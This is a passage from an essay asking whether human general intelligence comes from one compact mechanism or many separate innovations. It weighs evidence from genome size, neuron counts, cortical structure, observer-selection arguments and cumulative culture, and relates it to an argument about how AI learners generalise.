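An accurate model may also be an assembly of unrelated parts. The recovery procedure for goals estimates one transition at a time, so it would give the same result whether one mechanism produced all the agent's estimates or a thousand mechanisms each produced some. The theorems therefore don't support premise 4, that a blind search would find a general mechanism only if it were simple.

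## Human evolution as evidence for a compact mechanism

The theorems about competent agents put no limit on the size of an agent's world model. For people, we can at least put an upper limit on the size of the part that natural selection supplied, because nearly all of it has to pass through the genome.

### What the genome has room for

The human genome has about 3.1 billion chemical letters. There are four kinds of letter, so each carries at most 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with perhaps 100 trillion connections between them. It takes about 36 bits to pick out one neuron from 86 billion, so a list of where every connection ends would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

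The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a wiring diagram, and chance and experience supply most of the detail. Only part of the genome is available for these rules. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection preserves only about 8% of it, or roughly 62 megabytes, which also has to include the instructions for the liver and the immune system. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, more than 5,000 times as much as the preserved part.

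The genome's size is the firmest biological support for a short inherited description, but that description is short only relative to a list of the brain's connections. If a typical innovation took 200 bits to describe, a single megabyte would have room for 40,000 of them. The genome is too small to encode a separate instinct for everything an adult can do, but people could still inherit either one algorithm or a very large stock of innovations.

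It also limits only what people inherit, the counterpart of AlphaZero's training recipe, and not what they go on to learn.

### Six million years

Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor about 6 million years ago, the date that Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, use. At 25 years per generation, that is 240,000 generations. The two genomes differ by about 35 million single-letter substitutions, of which roughly half happened on the human side. Recording each of those 17.5 million changes by its distance from the previous one would take a little over 10 bits per change, or about 23 megabytes in all. Most of the changes probably had no effect on survival. (The list leaves out insertions, deletions and duplications, some of which were large.)

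It is harder to estimate how much of the difference selection could have produced, because the answer depends on the model. In simple models of asexual reproduction, selection adds about one bit per generation, or 30 kilobytes over 240,000 generations. If that limit applied to humans, the human additions would have to be tiny. Shulman and Bostrom also cite calculations by the physicist David MacKay, in whose model sexual reproduction raises the limit to roughly the square root of the number of places in the genome that matter. With 100 million such places, the limit would be 10,000 bits per generation, which is far too high to show that the human additions were small.

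The short time is better evidence that the change was small compared with what was already in an ape's brain. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) also argues that cognitive gains apparently didn't become exponentially harder to find, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". If it holds, it is evidence against a mechanism so tangled that each improvement made the next one harder, but a steady supply of separate innovations would also produce a steady pace.

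Some small genetic changes could have had large effects on the brain. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that extra copies of one short protein segment drove much of the growth of monkey, ape and human brains. This is only a hypothesis, but selection for brain size can work quickly in guppies. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) compared lines of guppies bred for larger or smaller brains. Breeders had selected the fish only for brain size, not for any particular skill, until the lines differed in relative brain mass by more than 15%. The number of neurons had changed to match, and earlier tests had found cognitive differences between the lines.

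### A scaled-up primate brain

Biologists used to explain human ability by the size of the brain relative to the body. By that measure, the human brain is several times larger than expected. But capuchin monkeys have much larger brains for their size than gorillas, which do better on cognitive tests. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) argues for counting neurons instead. She breaks brain tissue down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, stains those from neurons, and counts a sample.

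The counts showed that the relation between brain size and number of neurons differs among orders of mammals. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is 35 times as large, because its neurons are also bigger, while a primate brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as large. A capuchin has 3.7 billion neurons in a brain of 52 grams, but the capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion in a brain of 75 grams. Herculano-Houzel used these trends to predict how many neurons a human-sized brain would have if it followed the rodent rule or the primate one.

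| Billions of neurons | Rodent brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Primate brain of 1.5 kg (predicted) | Human brain (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The total number of neurons in the human brain is close to the primate prediction. The cortex, the folded outer layer that people usually credit with human thought, has about a third fewer neurons than predicted. It holds 19% of the brain's neurons, a similar share to many other mammals. A later paper, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, found that humans have the expected ratio of cortical neurons to neurons in the rest of the brain, and that some other primates have a higher ratio.

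Neuron counts support a short description of what changed in human evolution. A gorilla has about a third as many neurons as a person, and tripling the number of cells takes less than two extra rounds of division. That would be like changing the number of times a loop runs in a program.

The match is less exact than the table suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that the figure of 86 billion comes from the brains of four men. With so few, the data show only that the average for men is probably between 73 and 99 billion. The only other study he found used the same method on five elderly women. It measured an average of 67 billion neurons, and the true average is probably between 61 and 73 billion. The women's brains were lighter, at about 1,290 grams, but the primate rule predicts about 81 billion neurons for that weight. Goriely warns against building scaling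 laws on such numbers. The human brain might therefore have a fifth fewer neurons than the primate trend predicts, or slightly more. Either count is far above the rodent prediction of 12 billion, so the broad conclusion still holds.

The total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation, however. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human figure (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014). But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which leaves only about 6 billion for everything else, including the cortex. People have far more cortical neurons than elephants, though perhaps not more than every whale. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the main part of the cortex.

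The parts of the brain may not have grown in proportion either. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Those figures come from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann a century ago, and Herculano-Houzel cites modern measurements that contradict the idea of a specially enlarged prefrontal region. *A Brain for Speech* describes a compromise in which the prefrontal cortex grew together with other higher-order areas while areas for sensation and movement changed less, which is still growth by a fairly simple rule.

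A more basic limitation is that Herculano-Houzel's method destroys the brain's wiring before counting its neurons, and two brains with the same number of neurons could run very different algorithms. The counts make it plausible that humans needed no new mechanism, but they don't show whether the old mechanism was a single algorithm or a collection of specialised circuits. Enlarging either would keep the neuron counts on the primate trend.

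### More capacity or new faculties

Many theories explain human cognition by a special faculty, such as one for grammar or for understanding other minds. Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), argue that general differences in information processing confound the evidence for such faculties. A monkey that fails a test of grammar-like structure may be unable to represent the structure, or it may just lose track of the sequence. They propose that evolution increased the overall capacity to process information and share it among memory, attention and learning, and that this increase produced what look like new kinds of thought.

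In a 2020 experiment by Cantlon, Piantadosi and others, participants had to put symbols into nested order, like brackets inside brackets. Children and adults, including adults from an indigenous group in Bolivia, picked up the nested pattern spontaneously from ambiguous training. Monkeys did too, but only after more exposure. If the ability to nest were special to humans, the monkeys should not have learned the pattern at all.

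If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the human addition was compact in that it took only a small change to an existing system. But "capacity" is a quantity, like a computer's memory. Extra memory improves almost everything a computer does, even when its programs are unrelated. So general capacity explains why human abilities improved together without requiring a common algorithm. Herculano-Houzel similarly suggests that abilities could grow much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that they might jump when the number passes some threshold. Nobody has located such a threshold, but if one exists, a large difference in behaviour needn't mean an equally large difference in design.

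### One learning algorithm in the cortex

The structure of the cortex gives a stronger biological case for a compact algorithm. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers of characteristic types of neuron. He thinks the whole cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and that this algorithm is the main source of human intelligence. For readers who don't accept that, he argues from the whole brain instead. Its algorithm must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it changed little after the split from chimpanzees. Yet people with that same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets.

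The idea is older than Byrnes. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces it to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found a simple, uniform architecture across the cortex. The article contrasts this idea with evolved modularity, the view that the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular jobs.

Its defenders often cite experiments on ferrets. Researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. In a normal visual cortex, neighbouring neurons tend to respond to edges at the same angle, and these groups form an orderly map. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found similar groups in the rewired auditory cortex, although the map was less orderly. In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections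 directed to the auditory pathway*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested what rewired ferrets perceived, using animals that had learned to respond one way to lights and another to sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets responded as they would to a light.

In *Against Cortical Reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute the usual interpretation of this and many similar findings. They deny that cortex ever takes on a job unrelated to its original function, even early in life. Part of their argument is that brain maps usually label each patch of cortex by the input that drives it most strongly. Suppose a patch responds strongly to the index finger and weakly to the thumb. If the index finger is lost, researchers will now label the patch "thumb", as if the thumb had taken it over, even though the thumb's input was there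 all along. Makin and Krakauer think that injury or practice strengthens abilities the tissue already had, within a structural blueprint that limits what each area can do. The same objection applies to the visual cortex of people born blind, which may process braille using abilities it would have had anyway.

This weakens the claim that cortex is a blank slate that can learn anything. It does less to weaken the claim that different areas work alike. If a ferret's auditory cortex already had what it needed to pick out edges, then hearing and vision probably use similar computations. Makin and Krakauer's reading could even support a more uniform cortex than Byrnes needs, since he requires only that the areas learn in the same way.

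In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone*, Marblestone distinguishes a common learning rule from a common computation. If areas of the cortex share a learning rule, data and training signals shape their circuits in similar ways. If they share a computation, they also run the same algorithm from moment to moment. An artificial network usually has a common learning rule, gradient descent, which can produce a huge number of different computations inside it. A cortex with only a common learning rule would show that a compact way of learning can evolve, but what it had learned by adulthood could still be many separate tricks.

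The uniformity of the cortex also can't explain by itself what is special about people. A mouse's cortex has the same basic layers, but mice can't do astrophysics. Even if a cortical algorithm underlies human competence, something else has to account for the difference between people and mice, and the obvious candidate is size.

### No cortex for designing cars

Yudkowsky makes the same point about brain areas when he remarks that people design cars without a Car Design Cortex. No area evolved for algebra either. Reading is an especially clear case, because people invented writing only about 5,000 years ago and until recently most people couldn't read. Yet literate adults have a small region on the underside of the left side of the brain that responds strongly to written words, in nearly the same place in everyone. Selection can't have built a region for reading, so learning must have produced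 it.

Reading is therefore evidence for a general way of learning, but it also shows that learning can end in specialisation. An observer who scanned a literate adult's brain and knew nothing of history might well conclude that reading was an inherited module. The word region's consistent location also suggests that learning is not entirely unconstrained. The region probably develops there because that part of the visual system was already suited to fine shapes and well connected to language areas.

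Face recognition is the standard example of an inherited specialisation. The brain has regions that respond mainly to faces. But recognising faces mattered to our ancestors, and every infant also gets a great deal of practice at it, so we can't tell from adults alone whether evolution or practice produced these regions. In 2017, Arcaro and colleagues separated the two explanations by raising monkeys that never saw a face. The monkeys developed regions for other things they saw, but not for faces.

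That result favours learning, but a study of blind people complicates this interpretation. In 2020 Ratan Murty and colleagues had people who were blind from birth explore 3D-printed faces and other objects by touch. An area of their brains responded more to the faces than to the other objects, and it was in about the same place as the face region in sighted people. The connections to that area may exist from birth and make it the natural site for learning about faces through any sense. If so, infants might inherit only a rough layout and some bias in what they attend to.

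A short inherited description could also include many biases like these. A tendency to look at faces, a fear of heights and a taste for sugar may each take few bits to specify, and a few thousand such biases would fit easily in the genome. Some would help with only one problem. Others, such as curiosity or a tendency to copy successful people, would affect nearly everything a person learns.

### Many cell types and many genes

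The brain's cells are far more varied than they would need to be if the brain ran one algorithm on a simple circuit repeated many times. In 2023, Siletti and colleagues measured gene activity in more than 3 million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the adult human brain and sorted the cells into 461 clusters and more than 3,000 subclusters.

But much of the variety among neurons was in the midbrain and hindbrain, old structures that help control breathing, movement and basic drives. This is roughly what Byrnes expects, since he thinks that the cortex learns and that older regions supply specific innate drives and reflexes that give its learning a purpose. On his view, the brain as a whole is complicated, but the part responsible for general intelligence is fairly simple. Still, the cortex has dozens of cell types, and a widely used map from 2016 divides each half of it into 180 areas that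 differ in structure, activity or connections. Whether to call the cortex "nearly uniform" depends on how much those differences matter, which we can't determine from anatomy.

Human genetics raises a similar problem. In 2018, Savage and colleagues combined intelligence-test and related data from about 270,000 people and found 205 regions of the genome associated with the scores, each with a tiny effect. This appears to fit the many-innovations view.

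But a compact algorithm would produce the same pattern if many things affected how well it ran. A computer may run a very short program, yet its speed can depend on the processor, the memory, the power supply and the fan. Variants that slightly alter how neurons grow or use energy could affect every mental task without being part of any algorithm. Such studies are also blind to anything that all people share. If one mutation had created a general reasoning mechanism in our ancestors and everybody now carried it, it would account for none of the differences between people, and a study of those differences would never find it. The number of variants therefore says little about either view. (Whether the correlations *among* test scores say more is a separate question.)

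### How selection could favour something general

Natural selection builds complex adaptations only to conditions that recur, which raises the question of how it could produce a general ability at all. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby called human intelligence an enigma for this reason. Satoshi Kanazawa answered that unfamiliar problems came up often enough to favour a general ability, though never twice in the same form. Koenigshofer replies that rare events usually affect too few individuals to exert steady selection pressure.

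On his own account, natural selection gave people innate, implicit knowledge of the abstract relations that recur in almost every problem. This knowledge guides learning, so people facing a new problem don't have to consider every possible pattern.

His solution is compatible with a short inherited description. An expectation that causes come before their effects, or that similar things behave alike, might take very little code and would help almost everywhere. On the many-innovations view, these would be a few innovations that apply very widely.

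He also notes that researchers have found general intelligence in many other species. If they are right, the general mechanism is much older than the human line, and evolution over the last 6 million years mostly enlarged it. That fits the neuron counts well, but it fits less well with Soares's suggestion that a few insights separate people from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, unless those insights are mainly about growing a larger brain.

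### Only intelligent species ask

All this evidence comes from the history of a species that became intelligent, and only an intelligent species could have collected it. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In one, a smooth path of improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the other, workable algorithms are so rare that intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Either way, everyone who asks how intelligence evolved will find that it evolved on their planet, so our existence alone seems to be almost no evidence for one possibility over the other.

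Philosophers disagree about that last step. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of the set of all observers. If that set includes only evolved intelligent beings, every member will find that intelligence evolved in its past, so our finding this doesn't favour easy evolution over hard evolution. The self-indication assumption adds that our existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. It multiplies the odds of easy over hard evolution by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom note that drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable.

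Without the self-indication assumption, we need evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee we would see. Being human guarantees that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, but not that it evolved on other branches of the tree of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. The lines leading to humans and crows separated about 300 million years ago, yet a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Complex learning and tool use evidently evolved several times, so they can't have been extraordinarily hard to reach from those ancestors.

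This is encouraging for the compact-mechanism view, because crows and octopuses have brains laid out very differently from ours. Either a similar algorithm can run in quite different brains, or several different algorithms can produce this level of ability, and we can't tell which from this evidence. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that an octopus's algorithm might not scale up, just as a chess program plays chess very well but can't be extended to other work. No other living species has reached the human level, though humans may be part of the reason, since the first species to do so may prevent others from following.

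The timing of evolution gives a second kind of evidence. Shulman and Bostrom call a step "hard" if it would typically take longer than the whole period in which the Earth can support life. If intelligence required seven hard steps in a row, and the Earth had about 1.1 billion habitable years left when people appeared, then only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours. With 50 hard steps, the figure would be about 1 in 50,000, so intelligence probably required only a few.

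In the same model, the hard steps on successful planets tend to be spread over the whole history of life, and 6 million years is a very small part of that history. If there were seven hard steps and the last one completed human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six fell within the last 6 million years is under 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step has happened since our line split from the chimpanzees'. The other changes in the human line since then were the kind that ordinary selection produces.

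### Luck and description length

Observer selection weakens claims about how easily a search finds general intelligence more than it weakens claims about what the search found. Intelligent observers can only exist where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was, so their own existence is weak evidence about the odds. Genome size and the number of neurons in a brain are measurements of the actual result, and they would be the same even if that result had been a fluke.

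Premise 4 is more open to objection, because it infers that a mechanism is simple from the fact that a search without foresight found it. Our ancestors might have acquired a complicated mechanism by luck, but luck can explain only a limited amount of complexity. The chance of guessing a string of *k* bits at random is 1 in 2*ᵏ*, and 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 2³³²². So even if intelligence arises on just 1 planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, that much luck could account for only about 3,300 bits of design, or some 415 bytes. Any further complexity had to build up through steps that selection could favor.

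An infinite universe would remove the limit on luck, since any fluke would happen somewhere. But a fluke that needs 100 more bits of luck is about 10³⁰ times rarer, so most observers should expect their history to have needed little more luck than the minimum required to produce observers. Luck could explain a short mechanism that was very hard to reach, but it is a poor explanation for a long one. A long mechanism would have to be a stock of separately useful parts, which need hardly any luck. So observer selection does little to favor either a short mechanism or a stock of parts.

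Observer selection matters more for conclusions about other learners. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possible explanations for why crows and octopuses became clever but only people reached the human level. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve. The step up from crows or chimpanzees may be hard. Or the common ancestor of all these animals may, by extraordinary luck, have had a brain architecture that was easy to extend. If the third explanation is right, any observers should expect to find that their own ancestors' brains improved simply by getting larger. The tidy scaling of primate brains would then be no reason to expect gradient descent, or evolution on another planet, to find an architecture that scales as well.

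## Culture as an explanation of the human range

Some people alive 300,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but none of them did astrophysics. Calculus is only about 350 years old, and the first liquid-fuelled rocket flew in 1926. Like reading, these achievements are too recent for natural selection to explain. The obvious candidate is culture, meaning the knowledge, skills and habits that people learn from one another.

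No individual invented rocketry. Chinese soldiers fired gunpowder rockets about 800 years ago. The engineers who sent people to the Moon also relied on calculus, metallurgy and chemistry that others had developed, and about 400,000 people worked on the project. According to Premise 2, the learner is competent far beyond its training tasks, but much of this competence seems to belong to a society rather than to any one brain.

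### How culture accumulates

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2016) that people dominate the planet because groups learn from one another over generations, not because individuals are born especially clever. One of his examples, which the Canadian research organisation CIFAR retells, is John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845. The sailors spent three years there without learning how to survive, and all 129 died. The Inuit had inherited ways of hunting seals, finding fresh water, and building snow houses and heating them with seal-oil lamps.

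Such a store of techniques can grow without anyone planning it. A young hunter copies how an older one makes a spear, including details whose purpose neither of them understands. Occasionally someone changes a detail, perhaps by accident, and the new spear flies straighter. Others copy it, so the group keeps the improvement after its inventor dies. People also combine techniques, for example by gluing a stone blade to a spear. Ten techniques can be paired in 45 ways and a hundred in 4,950, so the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of techniques.

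Suppose, for illustration, that a tool requires ten improvements and each person has a 1 in 100 chance of finding any given one. One person has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding all ten. But a group of 100 people that keeps every improvement and looks for them in order will find about one per generation, and have all ten in roughly 250 years.

Culture is therefore a second outer search that keeps useful techniques, much as natural selection keeps useful genes. As in the many-innovations view, the result can be very complicated if each part helped when someone added it, but here the parts accumulate in a society.

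The process depends on reliable copying. If a technique passes along a chain of learners and each copies it correctly with probability *p*, the first to get it wrong will be, on average, learner number 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). Richard Ngo notes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles this average, from 10 to 20. At 99% it would be 100.

### The dispute over Tasmania

If a group holds the store of know-how, isolating the group might shrink that store. Henrich's main example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. According to Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016), a summary of his book, Henrich claims that Tasmanians then lost some of their know-how. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians, and archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites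 but not in recent ones.

Henrich proposed a mathematical explanation in 2004. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, and β measures by how much. A lucky or talented learner may therefore do better than the person they copied. If N people learn from one another, then:

average change in skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

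With β = 1 and α = 8, a skill improves only in groups of more than about 1,670 people. With α = 5, for an easier skill, about 83 people are enough. A group of 1,000 would gradually lose the difficult skill and keep the easy one.

The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that Tasmanian tools may simply have suited Tasmanian conditions. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the evidence linking population size to complex technology is weak, and that models like Henrich's rest on unrealistic assumptions about copying. If children learn mostly from their parents, for instance, a larger population helps much less. The timing also fits Henrich's explanation poorly, because Tasmanians went on making bone tools for more than 8,000 years after the sea cut them off.

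Neither explanation requires any change in Tasmanian brains. Whoever is right, people with the same inherited abilities can have very different ranges of techniques.

### Culturally learned ways of thinking

Culture also supplies ideas that people can apply to new problems. Henrich's 2016 lecture slides list number systems, ways of describing space, and concepts such as the wheel and the spring. The traditional number system of the Oksapmin people of New Guinea goes up to 27. Someone who has learned what a spring does can try one in a machine that nobody has built before.

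The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2018), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, goes further, arguing that imitation, language and mindreading (working out what other people think) are themselves products of culture. In her account, general learning mechanisms build these "cognitive gadgets" from social experience during childhood, just as they build the ability to read, so children are not born with them. Researchers already widely accepted that culture could refine behaviour, such as the scraping, grating, washing and boiling that make cassava safe to eat in West Africa. Heyes extends this to the mechanisms of thought, and says that neither teachers nor learners need to understand why a good variant works.

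On this account, people inherit little that is special. Marginal Revolution's *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) quotes a description of Heyes's book, according to which newborn humans and newborn chimpanzees have only subtly different minds. For example, human babies are friendlier and attend to different things. An adult would then have many specialised mechanisms, acquired one at a time, on top of general ones that are mostly much older than our species. This would support the many-innovations view of adults but leave open whether the inherited part is compact.

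Heyes thinks the gadgets spread because groups with them did better than groups without them. Olivier Morin objects that literacy, one of the most recent gadgets, did not spread in this way, and asks why the others should have. The speed at which a language can develop is another difficulty for Heyes. In the late 1970s, deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared sign language came together in new schools. Within about two decades they had created one, and each new group of young children made its grammar more systematic. This was cultural evolution, but it was so fast that the children probably had some inherited bias towards grammar.

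### Children and apes

Young children might be expected to outdo apes at every kind of task if humans inherited a better general mechanism, but mostly at social tasks if humans inherited mainly an aptitude for culture. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared these predictions by giving 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children could talk but were years away from school.

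| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Judging quantities after an addition | 64% | 69% | 61% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

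The figures are from Herrmann and colleagues. They conclude that people evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that apes lack.

The chimpanzees were 10 years old on average, and human brains take about two decades to mature, so a general human advantage might appear later despite the equal scores on physical tasks. In addition, 90% of the physical tasks could be answered correctly by guessing, compared with only a third of the social ones, which would have made differences in physical ability harder to detect. The largest gap was in learning from a demonstration, which was tested with a human demonstrator and only three trials per participant. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies using the same social tasks, it made no significant difference whether apes dealt with a human or another ape.

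The children also did better at three of the four tasks about physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability may therefore be a general understanding of hidden causes, with other people's intentions as a special case. That would be much closer to a compact general mechanism, because it would apply to both objects and people.

### The record in stone

Stone tools give a rough date for when people began to depend on accumulated techniques. *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) compares ancient toolmaking with what is possible without cumulative culture. The baseline comes from the tools of other primates, stoneworking by people with no experience of it, and random flaking.

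ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that toolmaking took 1 to 6 steps until about 1.8 million years ago, which is within the baseline, and 4 to 7 steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, which is at most slightly above it. After that, it took 5 to 18 steps. By these counts, cumulative culture would cover only the last tenth of the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

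Other evidence points to a similar date. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* (Colagè and d'Errico, 2025) estimates how people would have had to teach 103 practices from the Paleolithic, the long period before farming. It concludes that people could explain things openly, perhaps with both gestures and words, by at least 600,000 years ago, and that 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was a crucial period for modern language. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* also places the earliest evidence of cumulative culture in this broad period, partly because attaching a stone point to a handle is extremely hard to learn just by watching.

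However, stone is only part of the record. Wood, hide and plant fibre usually rot, so complex techniques that used them could be much older. *Complexity and technological evolution* warns against some of the evidence for rising complexity, such as counts of important scientific discoveries, because discoveries can become more numerous without becoming more complex. Paige and Perreault at least measured complexity directly.

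Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the African record of simple, early Oldowan tools long enough to suggest that people had lost the knowledge. That may mean every generation taught the next, but there would also be no long gaps if people could easily reinvent these tools.

The dates are a problem for any account in which culture alone explains the human range. *Homo erectus*, which appeared almost 2 million years ago, already had a larger brain than earlier species, more than a million years before the jump in tool complexity. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes how simpler traditions could have contributed to this growth in brain size. Better tools would have provided richer food, which could feed a larger brain, and hominins with larger brains could learn to make better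 tools.

### Why the human leap was so fast

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that passing on knowledge explains why humans succeeded so suddenly. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against using human history to predict a sudden jump in AI abilities. A brain that changes twice a second makes about 1.2 billion changes in 20 years, while natural selection takes one step in that time. In most species, whatever an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope calculates that if people pass on even one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

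Pope's figure depends on treating one change in a brain as equal to a whole generation of selection. On the most generous estimate mentioned earlier, selection can add 10,000 bits per generation. If a change in the brain is worth one bit, the ratio for a single brain falls to about 12, though a population contains many brains. The figure is therefore very uncertain, but calculus spread around the world in a few centuries, faster than any genetic change could have.

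More importantly for premises 1 and 2, Pope points out that modern people are new learners who grow up with different data, not ancestral brains dropped into an unfamiliar world. An astrophysicist has spent perhaps 20 years practising mathematics and physics and correcting mistakes. Natural selection did not act on our ancestors' ability to do astrophysics, but the subject falls well within the astrophysicist's own training. Success at astrophysics is therefore evidence about the inherited way of learning, and much weaker evidence about what an adult brain contains.

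It is less clear that passing on knowledge *started* the leap. Other animals also transmit some of what they learn, through imitation or by changing the places where their young grow up. These methods convey far less than speech. A young beaver, for example, inherits a dam but no improvements to its design. Knowledge is useful to any animal, so if passing on more of it was an easy way to succeed, it is odd that only one lineage took this so far. Perhaps our ancestors already passed on as much as was worth the effort, until fire, closer cooperation or symbolic communication made it worth passing on more.

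We also cannot infer the cause from modern children's talent for learning from others, because humans have been evolving alongside culture for thousands of generations. Similarly, adults in dairy-farming populations often digest milk unusually well, but that ability spread along with dairy farming, so it does not explain how dairy farming began.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, attributes the leap to a change in what evolution selected for. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he argues that chimpanzees did not evolve under selection for technology, science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but there was little selection pressure for them. Culture helps groups enormously, but selection acts on individuals, who may gain almost nothing by teaching others. Progress could therefore look abrupt once selection began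 to favour these skills, even without a sudden change in general intelligence.

Ngo gives 45% to Christiano's explanation, that selection did not directly favour cultural skills in other animals, partly because language is useless without both a speaker and a listener. He doubts that selection overlooked something so useful. Many kinds of altruism began among relatives and spread, and language might have too. He gives 40% to the idea that advanced cultural skills aren't much use to a species until its other abilities are nearly human. This fits the arithmetic of copying, since a cleverer animal makes fewer errors and the value of culture rises steeply as errors fall. The remaining 15% goes to the idea that such skills are too complex to evolve without those other abilities. Ngo calls these estimates very rough. If either of the last two explanations is right, culture depended on a good deal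 of existing general ability.

In an exchange with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky argued that it doesn't matter much what selection was rewarding. He reasoned that because a fairly small number of added genes made a great many domains accessible at once, some small change in design must generalise very widely. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes a related point, that when a search moving in small steps suddenly gains a lot of ability, the landscape it is crossing must be steep in places. But a small genetic change that made people better at copying would also have made many domains accessible, by giving them access to everything their neighbours knew. Yudkowsky acknowledged that people got from handaxes to nuclear plants partly by adding mental techniques that required no new brain design.

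### Three ways culture and a general mechanism could be related

Culture might replace a general mechanism, so that people with roughly the general abilities of an ape can do astrophysics by following recipes passed down through culture. Alternatively, the capacity for culture might itself be the general mechanism. Or culture and general reasoning might have developed together, each making the other more useful.

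Replacement is the hardest position to defend. In the late 1940s, two psychologists raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and she learned to say only about four words. Chimpanzees' poor control of their voices may explain that result, but the bonobo Kanzi, who learned to use a few hundred written symbols and to strike flakes from stone, never came close to learning algebra either. Growing up among people is evidently not enough, because the learner must also be able to absorb what they know.

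Some people must also extend what they absorb. Kepler found that Mars moves in an ellipse by using other people's measurements of the planet and a curve that Greek geometers had studied some 1,800 years earlier. His own step was small compared with what he inherited, but no teacher could have shown him how to take it. Inherited methods can't fully explain the range of human abilities if people keep inventing new methods.

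Traditions alone don't produce science, either. Some groups of chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and others don't. In 2024, Alice Bridges and colleagues reported that some bumblebees learned to open a two-step puzzle box from a trained bee, although no bee had worked it out alone. Human culture must therefore differ from theirs in more than the ability to learn from others what an individual could not discover alone.

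The capacity for culture is a better candidate for the general mechanism, since even a simple tendency to copy successful people would help in every domain. But imitation, language and teaching could be separate innovations, each widely useful. Copying alone also won't teach anyone calculus, because a student has to solve problems that the teacher never demonstrated, so learning advanced culture seems to require some of the general reasoning that culture was supposed to replace as the explanation.

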